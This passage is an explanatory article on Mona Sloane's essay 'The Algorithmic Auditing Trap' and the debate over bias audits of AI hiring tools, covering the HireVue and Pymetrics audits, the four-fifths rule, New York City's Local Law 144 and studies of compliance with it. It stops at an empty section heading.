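# Mona Sloane's "The Algorithmic Auditing Trap" and the debate over AI audits

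## What did Sloane's essay argue, and what prompted it?

*The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* is an opinion essay about the business of checking algorithms for bias. It came out in March 2021 in OneZero, a publication on the blogging platform Medium, when a few new firms had begun to inspect other companies' software for a fee. Mona Sloane, the sociologist who wrote it, was then a senior research scientist at New York University's Center for Responsible AI. She is now an assistant professor of data science and media studies at the University of Virginia, according to Public Books' *Mona Sloane* page, and published a book on AI and social life, *Predicted*, in May 2026.

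Sloane worried that an audit can make a company look good without changing anything, and can make a worthless product look sound. This account of the essay is based on a short summary by NYU Tandon, NYU's engineering school, and the passages the school quotes on its website.

### What counts as an audit

An algorithmic audit examines an automated system against a stated expectation, which may come from a law, a contract or the seller's own claims. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare AI auditing with older kinds of auditing in fields such as finance and medicine. They point out that because an audit measures a product against set expectations, it does not always leave room for broader questions about what happens to people once the system is in use. Most of the argument over Sloane's essay concerns the bias audit, which compares a system's results across groups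 defined by traits such as sex and race.

Auditors also sort audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or the partner's agent examines it, as when a public agency buys software and has it tested for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent outsider examines it. Raji and colleagues give two examples of third-party audits: the US Food and Drug Administration checking a medical AI tool before it goes on sale, and a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

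Those are very different kinds of outsider, since Facebook brought in its own examiner. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under the European Union's AI Act, uses a stricter definition, under which anyone working under contract to the developer is a second party, including big consulting firms, and only organisations with no such contract are third parties. A consultant hired by a vendor can therefore be a third party under one definition and a second party under the other. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the confusion and recommend examining the arrangements behind the label, such as who selects the auditor, who pays and whether anyone has to publish the result.

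### The argument, step by step

In the passages NYU quotes, Sloane's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Algorithms score people in health care, welfare, hiring and education. The software analyses data about a person to estimate how likely some future event is, for instance that the person will fall badly ill and need care. The resulting "risk score" then guides a decision in the present, such as who gets which resources. Sloane writes that the technology has disproportionate effects on racial minorities, poorer people, women and people with disabilities.
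2. A new industry sells audits of these systems. Its startups promise to check models for bias or for compliance with the law.
3. The term "algorithmic audit" has no clear definition.
4. An audit can therefore sound rigorous and still be toothless. Worse, audits can "legitimize technologies that shouldn't even exist because they are based on dangerous pseudoscience."

People in the auditing industry were saying much the same about the third step. Jacob Appel, chief strategist at the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), told VentureBeat in January 2021 that an audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered. Even a bill then before New York's city council, which would have required yearly audits of hiring tools (software that finds, screens, scores or ranks job applicants), did not specify how to do them. HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated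 hiring tech really mean?* later found three vendors using the word "audit" for different things. Pymetrics had computer scientists test its code and data. HireVue had consultants read documents and interview people. Humanly had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for language biased by age or gender.

Financial pressure tends to make audits weak, whereas a missing definition alone might only make them vary. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gives the best account of this pressure in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. With no agreed rules, an auditor can examine one model or many, run its own statistics or accept the client's, and publish everything or nothing. The client is paying, and auditors who cannot sell their services go out of business. Clients are also wary of hard audits for legal reasons. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, said in The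 Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company could not fix, and so deprive it of "plausible deniability".

A clear definition would not solve the problem of pseudoscience if it covered only bias. Suppose a tool scores applicants by their facial expressions, and these reveal nothing about how well someone will do a job. A careful auditor could still find that the tool passes men and women at equal rates, and the vendor could advertise the finding. Sloane returned to the problem in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022), which proposes a matrix of questions for examining what a hiring tool assumes about people. The paper cites her 2021 essay when it likens the ideas behind some hiring tools to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from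 faces. This suggests that such tools were among the technologies she had in mind in the essay.

Sloane criticizes what audits can become, but she does not reject auditing. The essay's subtitle calls bias audits "a promising idea", and in the text she describes auditing as a "potentially impactful approach". NYU's summary is harsher than the sentences it quotes, since it says she explains that audits may be no more trustworthy than the systems they check.

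Two years later, Sloane was still raising the problem of definitions. "There is no standard for AI audits currently," she told a reporter for Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* (2023). She said firms were racing to set the standard "by way of doing it" instead of waiting for a government agency to say what an audit should look like. NYU Tandon's piece of the same title presents her remark as a caution against relying on audits. The remark also makes the lack of a standard look more troubling than it did in 2021, because if nobody writes the rules, the habits of the firms that sell the most audits will become the rules, and those firms have an interest in pleasing their clients.

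### The HireVue audit

NYU's quotations don't mention a company by name, so we can only guess whether a particular case prompted the essay. But a dispute over one audit, two months before the essay appeared, was the field's clearest example yet of what Sloane described.

HireVue, a company in Utah, sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video. More than 700 companies were using its products, including Unilever and Hilton. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Kahn (2021) in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that about a fifth of its customers also used its algorithms to assess the answers. Some of those algorithms analyzed the applicant's face. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. In its summary of the complaint, EPIC (2021) said that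 HireVue claimed to measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", and that its tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

HireVue hired ORCAA, whose founder was known for *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book sharply critical of algorithms. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020, and HireVue released the report on 12 January 2021. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments to hire campus recruits and others early in their careers. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and dependability, based on their recorded answers and performance in psychometric games. It then ranked the applicants. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

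ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and interviewed people with a stake in the system: HireVue staff, a client, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It set out their concerns in a grid, discussed with HireVue which were most pressing, and listed the steps HireVue planned to take.

The main measure of bias was the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In ORCAA's worked example, 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, so the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination. Before the audit, HireVue already had a policy of withholding any assessment that showed a gap that was both large by this kind of measure and unlikely to be due to chance. ORCAA concluded that the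 assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

The audit did lead to the discovery of a problem. HireVue's system set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they seemed to contain too little information, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnicity. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a key cause, and minority applicants gave them more often. HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap in referrals. It is less clear whether this helped those applicants, since software now scored answers that a person would have scored before.

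ORCAA's audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews for a particular client. VentureBeat found no analysis of training data or code in the report, and Engler adds that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. ORCAA also relied on HireVue to report which repairs it had completed.

ORCAA treated validity even more narrowly, asking whether the models gave the same scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. A model can match reviewers' scores and still be useless to an employer if those scores have little to do with how people perform at work. HireVue had a different auditor, Landers Workforce Science, examine the scientific basis of its assessments. In April 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that Landers had found the company generally met or exceeded industry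 standards for building such assessments.

ORCAA was open about most of these limits. It wrote in its report that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the main finding as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", replacing the report's "The" with the company's name in brackets. In the report, "the assessments" are the ready-made ones for early-career applicants, but the altered quotation seems to cover everything HireVue sells. HireVue did go on to say that ORCAA had audited an early-career assessment, but called this "a representative use case", which is close to the opposite of what ORCAA wrote.

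Engler made the complaint first in a Fast Company article, which Jonathan Low (2021) reposted on his blog as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. He accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that its assessments in general were free of bias, when the audit had skipped the ones that had drawn criticism. He could not quote the report to prove it, because HireVue made anyone who downloaded it agree not to share it. Auditors were annoyed too. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring firm Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was undermining "the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning ORCAA's thoughtful work into marketing material. Bloomberg Government later reported the charge as "audit-washing", which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look acceptable.

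HireVue rejected these criticisms. Parker told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the results and that he was proud of them. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the report was public and that the press release had stated the scope. She said ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, and that it overlapped heavily with the assessments most applicants take.

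This reply is partly correct. The release did name the early-career assessment, and anyone willing to accept the terms could read the report. The reply is weaker on "representative". HireVue may well be right about the overlap, but that was its own opinion, and the release presented it in the middle of an account of an outside audit. Zuloaga's most interesting claim, made to HR Brew, was that HireVue had put no limits on what ORCAA could see and had supplied every analysis it requested. If so, the audit was narrow at least partly because of ORCAA's own method, not because of secrecy at HireVue. That fits Sloane's complaint about the missing definition, since a respected auditor with a cooperative client could leave the data and code unexamined and still call the result an algorithmic audit.

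Some observers thought the critics were being hard on a company that had volunteered for scrutiny. Kahn called HireVue a pioneer and an example for other businesses, though he acknowledged that damage control might have been part of its motive. He added that ordinary hiring by humans is not especially fair. Even Engler agreed that the audit may have helped HireVue improve its product.

The press release also announced that HireVue had removed visual analysis from all its new assessments early in 2020. The company said language processing had improved so much that visual analysis added little. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data typically contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Yet in 2019, VentureBeat reports, a HireVue executive had said that 10 to 30 per cent of competency scores could be tied to facial analysis.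 Those figures measure different things, but if both are right, applicants' faces affected their scores far more than they helped to predict performance. Parker told VentureBeat that bad press was also a reason for the change. Older models kept using facial data until their annual review, and EPIC objected that HireVue would go on analysing speech and intonation, with similar risks.

The phase-out had begun before ORCAA started work, so the audit did not cause it. ORCAA's report lists two concerns about facial analysis: that it might make applicants uncomfortable, and that the software might flag people with head or face coverings for human review more often than others. The report does not address whether a face can show how well somebody will do a job.

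## Can a bias audit show that a system rests on a false premise?

A bias audit usually cannot show whether a hiring tool is sound or worthless. The impact ratio, the main measure in the HireVue audit, depends only on how many people in each group applied and how many the tool selected. It does not include how well the selected people later do their jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. That is below 0.80, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

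Software can pass this test without measuring anything about the applicants. Suppose, to use an example that isn't Sloane's, that it secretly flips a coin for each one. Men and women have the same chance of passing, so the ratio of their pass rates tends towards 1 as the number of applicants grows. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. With ten men and ten women, it would fall below 0.80 more than half the time, even though the software still favours neither group.

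### The missing half of the test

The four-fifths rule began as the first step of a longer procedure in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with other US agencies. Officials generally treat a breach of the rule as evidence of "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group, but the 0.80 threshold is only a rule of thumb. They may find adverse impact from a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, or decide against it when a larger gap is based on very few people.

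The second step concerns validity. An employer whose test has an adverse impact must in most cases show that the test is valid, and the guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Criterion-related validity:** scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance.
- **Content validity:** the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.
- **Construct validity:** the test really measures a characteristic, such as a mental ability, that matters for the job. More generally, construct validity is whether a measure captures the thing it claims to measure.

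However, if the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to validate any part of it, so the coin-flipper never reaches the second step. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the one question about any screening device under US civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That is a fair account of the law's purpose, but under the guidelines an employer rarely has to answer the question until a gap between groups appears. This makes sense for a law against discrimination, which leaves employers largely free to use poor hiring methods as long as they treat groups evenly. It makes less sense as a general check on hiring software, and a bias audit that stops at the ratio includes only the first step of the guidelines.

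The EEOC now plans to withdraw the guidelines. According to National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Auditors could still calculate the ratio in a spreadsheet without the guidelines, but employers would find the advice on validation harder to replace.

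### Examining what a tool assumes

In their "love triangle" paper, Sloane and colleagues give two reasons why a good result for one tool can mislead. The first is that employers use hiring tools in a chain. In their example, a company audits its résumé parser, which ranks résumés against a job description, and corrects it for gender bias. But the résumés come from a recruiting tool that mostly invites men to apply. If the recruiting tool brings in, say, 800 men and 200 women, and the parser passes half of each, the parser's impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the shortlist still has four men for every woman.

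A wider bias audit could catch that by following applicants through the whole chain, but it could not catch the second problem. Sloane and colleagues illustrate this one by adding a tool that judges applicants' trustworthiness from a video interview. The tool is based on the idea that facial expressions or dilated pupils reveal a person's inner state, and such claims, they write, have largely failed to show scientific validity. More balanced data would not fix the tool. Checking that it works "as intended" would not help either, because the intention rests on the false claim.

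Their remedy is the Socio-Technical Matrix, a form with seven entries for an auditor to fill in:

1. the name of the tool
2. the stage of hiring at which the employer uses it
3. its goal
4. the data it uses
5. its function, meaning how it turns the data into a result
6. the assumption that makes the result seem useful
7. its "epistemological roots", meaning where the assumption came from and what its critics say.

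An auditor can get much of this from sales material, interviews and inspection of the software. Tracing the roots requires archival research or observing the people who build and use the tool. Sloane and colleagues say existing audits may cover the goal, data and function but generally omit the stage, the assumptions and the roots. They tried the matrix on four products that employers use to screen applicants.

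| Product | What it assesses | Data | Assumption | Roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiretual | Experience | Résumés, professional and social media profiles, the company's own database | Profiles show who fits a job | Social network theory: your connections reveal who you are |
| Codility | Skill | Coding exercises | Test performance predicts job skills | Vocational aptitude testing: test scores predict ability |
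| Pymetrics | Ability | Scores in computer games | Gameplay predicts success at work | Eugenics: ability is innate and testing can reveal it |
| Humantic | Personality | Résumés, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles | Personality predicts job fit | Personality types: personality is stable and predicts performance |

The assumptions column is useful because each entry is a claim that someone could test. The roots column is harder to defend as part of an audit, because a method's history does not prove it invalid. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which scientists use every day. A test with a respectable history can still be useless for a particular job.

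Deciding which roots a system has is also a matter of judgement. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Sloane and two colleagues traced Humantic to physiognomy, or face-reading. The later version traces it to personality types instead, which seems to better fit a product that uses résumés and online profiles. But if the same researchers changed their minds about one product, two auditors could easily disagree about it.

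Sloane and colleagues allow that an examination might show a tool's underlying concept to be "sound and necessary" for a hiring decision, so they do not treat the concept's history as decisive. They filled in the table from public information and historical research, without the interviews that the full method requires. They call the matrix "a proposal" that others still need to apply and evaluate.

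### The Pymetrics audit

Sloane and colleagues cite an audit of Pymetrics as an example of the narrow kind. It is a good test of their complaint because it was careful within its limits.

Pymetrics asks applicants to play twelve short computer games. Typically 50 to 100 strong performers already in the job play first, and a model learns how their play differs from that of a comparison group. The model then scores applicants by how closely their play resembles that of the strong performers. Pymetrics promises that every model it releases has an impact ratio of at least 0.80. It checks this before release on a separate group of past players, usually more than 10,000.

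Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, tested that promise. The auditors, computer scientists at Northeastern University, read the company's source code in the summer of 2020 and worked through the data from one complete client project. They had five questions:

- **Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly?** It did.
- **Do the models use sex or race as an input?** They did not, and the training data held no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes.
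- **Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying doctored data?** The auditors tried and failed.
- **Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model?** Nothing in the software prevented it. But staff had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist had to review the work, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
- **Does the way Pymetrics prepares its data distort the test?** Some groups had more missing data than others, for instance because players had skipped games. Filling the gaps by other methods made no substantial difference to the ratios.

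The auditors could not directly check whether the past players resembled real applicants. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed, subject to this and other stated limits.

Pymetrics paid for the audit, and the auditors took steps to limit the company's influence. The money went to the university as a grant, paid in full before Pymetrics saw the findings. The auditors published the contract and the budget. They kept their test methods secret from the company, and they had the right to publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. They defended taking the money by arguing that few people can afford to do audits if only unpaid ones count as objective. Four Pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, though the auditors say the company did not materially write or alter the methods or results.

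None of these safeguards widened the audit's scope. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black men. They also did not investigate whether the games measure human capabilities or whether those capabilities matter at work, writing that as computer scientists they were not able to. This supports Sloane and colleagues' advice that audit teams should include psychologists and other social scientists.

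An audit like this one can be defended on good grounds. It answered the question it set and listed at length what it left out. No audit covers everything, and an employer who reads the list has no reason to think the auditors proved that the games work. In practice, though, "passed" is easier to repeat than the list, and HireVue's press release had just shown how a company can blur an auditor's caveats.

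Even so, the case does not establish Sloane's strongest claim, because it does not show that Pymetrics sells pseudoscience. The games derive from peer-reviewed psychological studies, and the company showed the auditors a confidential presentation of its own validation results. The audit left open whether the product works, so the case does not show an audit lending credit to a product that doesn't. An audit legitimises a bad tool only if somebody takes a finding about fairness as a finding about quality, and the auditors did not study how employers understood the result.

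### Testing an assumption from outside

Auditors can also test validity, and Sloane helped to do it. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Sloane and colleagues (2022) examined Humantic AI (listed as Humantic in the table above) and its rival Crystal. Both products infer a job candidate's personality from written material such as a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. The theory behind them holds that personality is fairly stable. If so, a tool that measures personality should not give the same person different scores for reasons unrelated to personality.

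The researchers recruited 94 graduate students at New York University; 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. They made several versions of each résumé, such as a PDF and a plain-text file, and ran them through the two tools at different times between November 2020 and September 2021. Subscriptions to the tools cost about $3,000.

Rhea and colleagues mainly measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two versions of the input put the candidates in exactly the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They took 0.90 as the minimum for a psychological test and 0.95 as the desirable standard. They also checked whether one version generally scored higher than the other, because a tool can keep candidates in the same order and still give higher scores to, say, people who submit a PDF.

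Both tools gave stable scores when the researchers submitted the same material twice in quick succession, but after 31 days only Crystal's scores were still stable. Crystal's scores were unstable across file formats. Humantic AI's scores were stable across formats, but not when the researchers added a LinkedIn link to a résumé. Neither tool gave stable scores across sources such as a résumé and a LinkedIn profile, even though both vendors let employers compare candidates across sources.

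The researchers found one reason for Humantic AI's odd behaviour by accident. The tool permanently linked a person's email address to their LinkedIn profile. When the researchers used their own accounts to submit résumés that were blank except for an email address, the tool returned the same personality score as before.

The audit had weaknesses. All the participants were graduate students in technical subjects at one university, and correlations tend to be lower in a group of similar people. A person may also write differently on LinkedIn than in a résumé, so some variation between sources is weaker evidence against the system than a score that changes with the file format. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, though collaborating might have let them examine the company's data and models. They also could not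 rule out that the company changed its product once it knew about the audit.

They got a clear result without that access. A measure must be reliable to be valid, so a tool that fails on reliability also fails on validity. Humantic AI advertised accuracy of 80 to 100 per cent, and Crystal 80 per cent. Neither company explained how it had tested this. Both products score people on DiSC, a scheme of four traits such as dominance and steadiness, and DiSC's own website says it is "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

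A reliable tool may still be invalid, as Rhea and colleagues acknowledge. A tool that scored applicants by coin flip would pass a bias audit and fail a stability audit. But a tool that ranked applicants by the day of the month on which they were born would probably pass both, since birthdays never change and hardly differ between men and women. Pseudoscience that gives consistent results, which could include reading character from the shape of a face, is the hardest kind to expose from outside. Exposing it would require comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work, and those records belong to employers and vendors. Wilson and colleagues suggested that Pymetrics use the data it collects from clients over time for such studies, and urged it to publish the validation results it had shown them in confidence.

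## Have audit laws supplied the missing definition, standards and independence?

A law could force employers and vendors to open the records that outside researchers lack. New York City's council had an early chance to write one. It had been considering a bill on yearly bias audits of hiring tools for about a year when Sloane's essay came out, and it passed the bill as Local Law 144 in November 2021. The law gave the bias audit a narrow legal definition. Auditors must compare a tool's results across groups, but nobody has to show that the tool works.

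### The dispute over the bill

Critics of hiring tools disagreed about whether a weak audit law would be better than none. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist and the founding director of the NYU centre where Sloane worked, strongly supported the bill. But in her *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), she said it needed much more work if audits were to be "more than a rubber stamp". She wanted auditors to explain why the features a tool relies on are relevant to the job, to test whether it finds good candidates "better than a random coin flip", and to all use the same public criteria. Tools that judge applicants by their body language and speech on video were, she said, at best "an elaborate random number generator". Her proposals, made four months before Sloane's essay appeared, would have required auditors to check for pseudoscience.

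The day before Stoyanovich testified, twelve civil society groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the New York Civil Liberties Union, told the bill's sponsor they could not support it as drafted. In their letter, Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), they warned that vendors might be able to comply by running a token audit of their own products. They also pointed out that the bill had no penalty for selling or using a tool that an audit found to be biased.

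By April 2021, a month after Sloane's essay, some of these groups had hardened their position. Thirteen organisations, four of which had signed the first letter, asked the council to replace the audit requirement with a moratorium on hiring tools until it could devise workable rules. Their letter, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, makes both of Sloane's main complaints, that there was "no consensus on what an effective bias audit would look like" and that the audits would give sellers "a veneer of due diligence".

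Stoyanovich argued for acting because the pandemic had put many people out of work, and unaccountable software could make it harder for those from disadvantaged backgrounds to find new jobs. Groups seeking changes to the bill feared that a weak law would protect the software's sellers rather than job seekers. The final law met some of their requests.

| Request | Final law and rules |
|---|---|
| Auditors from outside the company | Yes |
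| Audits of tools in use, not just before sale | Yes, every year; the employer is responsible |
| Evidence that the tool finds good candidates | No |
| Tests of accessibility and a search for less discriminatory alternatives | No |
| A penalty for using a tool that an audit finds to be biased | No, though other discrimination laws still apply |
| A new right for applicants to sue | No, though they keep their existing rights |
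| Reports to the city's Commission on Human Rights | No; employers post a summary on their own websites |

### What the law means by a bias audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must at least test whether the tool has a disparate impact, meaning that it produces worse results for people of some sexes, races or ethnicities. The law left the details, including how to calculate disparate impact, to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

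The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The Pymetrics audit left out combined groups. Under the rule, the auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a pass or fail. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0, which means equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 18 men and two women, the ratio for interviews is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. The rules don't require the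 auditor to calculate that figure.

One of the department's worked examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 75 per cent of Hispanic men above the median but 25 per cent of Asian women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so a real auditor should be cautious about that figure. The department presents this as a model of how to do the audit, but does not suggest that the auditor ask what "culture fit" is or whether software can measure it.

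A poor audit result does not bar an employer from using the tool either. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that Local Law 144 itself does not require employers to act on the auditor's findings. The employer only has to publish a summary of the audit and give applicants ten business days' notice before using the tool. The summary must include the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the rates and ratios for each group. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one.

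The same document excludes software that searches for potential candidates and invites them to apply, so it leaves out the recruiting tool that mostly invited men in Sloane and colleagues' example.

The independence rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the vendor or the employer during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. They rule out the in-house audit that the civil society groups feared. But the vendor or employer can still choose and pay the auditor, so the commercial pressure Engler described remains. An auditor hired this way would still be a second party under the stricter of the two definitions of a third party discussed earlier. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

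The department also declined to set requirements for test data, saying it wanted to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices". Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. The decision left part of the standard to the firms selling audits, which is what Sloane complained about to Bloomberg Government that year.

### What employers published

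For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. After checking the findings and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

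The study cannot show whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers for which students found no audit report were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a score gets, so an employer with no report might use no hiring tool, use one in a way that falls outside the law, or be hiding an unflattering audit. The report might also be somewhere the students didn't look. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether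 it is complying.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Some also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The researchers calculate that fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.60 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but their figures are what one would expect if employers were doing so.

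Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had more audits to examine in their later study, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Eleven auditing firms wrote the reports, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote 56 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published a report.

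Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with any low ratio, and one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. In the city's worked example of a résumé screener, 22 of the 23 ratios are above 0.80. The exception is 0.789 for Native American women, of whom 17 applied and seven passed. If one more had passed, the ratio would have been 0.90. So neither the 53 per cent nor the nine low ratios out of 386 can show how many of the tools were biased.

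Missing data makes the ratios even harder to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates that are possible when data is missing. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* passed, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*). The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and failed, and the upper one that they all belong to it and passed.

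Suppose 50 of 100 known Black applicants passed, the most successful group had a pass rate of 55 per cent, and the race of another 20 applicants is unknown. The published ratio would be 0.91, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.76 if all 20 were Black and failed, or as high as 1.06 if all 20 were Black and passed. On the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being compared, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The share falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

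The audits were also inconsistent in ways that a clear standard should have prevented:

- An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 under the city's definition, because the most successful group is the benchmark. Yet 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.
- Some auditors who used test data invented the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Others used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Neither method reveals anything about how a tool treats real people.
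- Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The rules let employers pool their data, so this may have been legal, but a reader could not tell how any one of them was using the software.

Some companies still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. These claims are better evidence for Sloane's worry than the Pymetrics case, because the companies gave broad assurances based on incomplete audits.

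### Enforcement

The department was an odd choice to enforce the law. In June 2025, its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the council that the bias audit had been an "undefined concept" when the law passed, that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources for the work (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that it had not received a significant number of complaints.

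Six months later, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The staff also found that 75 per cent of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. That helps to explain why the department had so few complaints, though many applicants would not have known they had anything to complain about.

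Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the Comptroller found the department did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office when deciding whether the law covered a tool. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of tools.

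Enforcement may now get tougher. The city has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have an interest in making the risk sound large, but the department does have more staff. If enforcement does get tougher, more employers will publish their ratios, but the audits still won't have to examine whether the tools work.

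### Later laws on hiring tools

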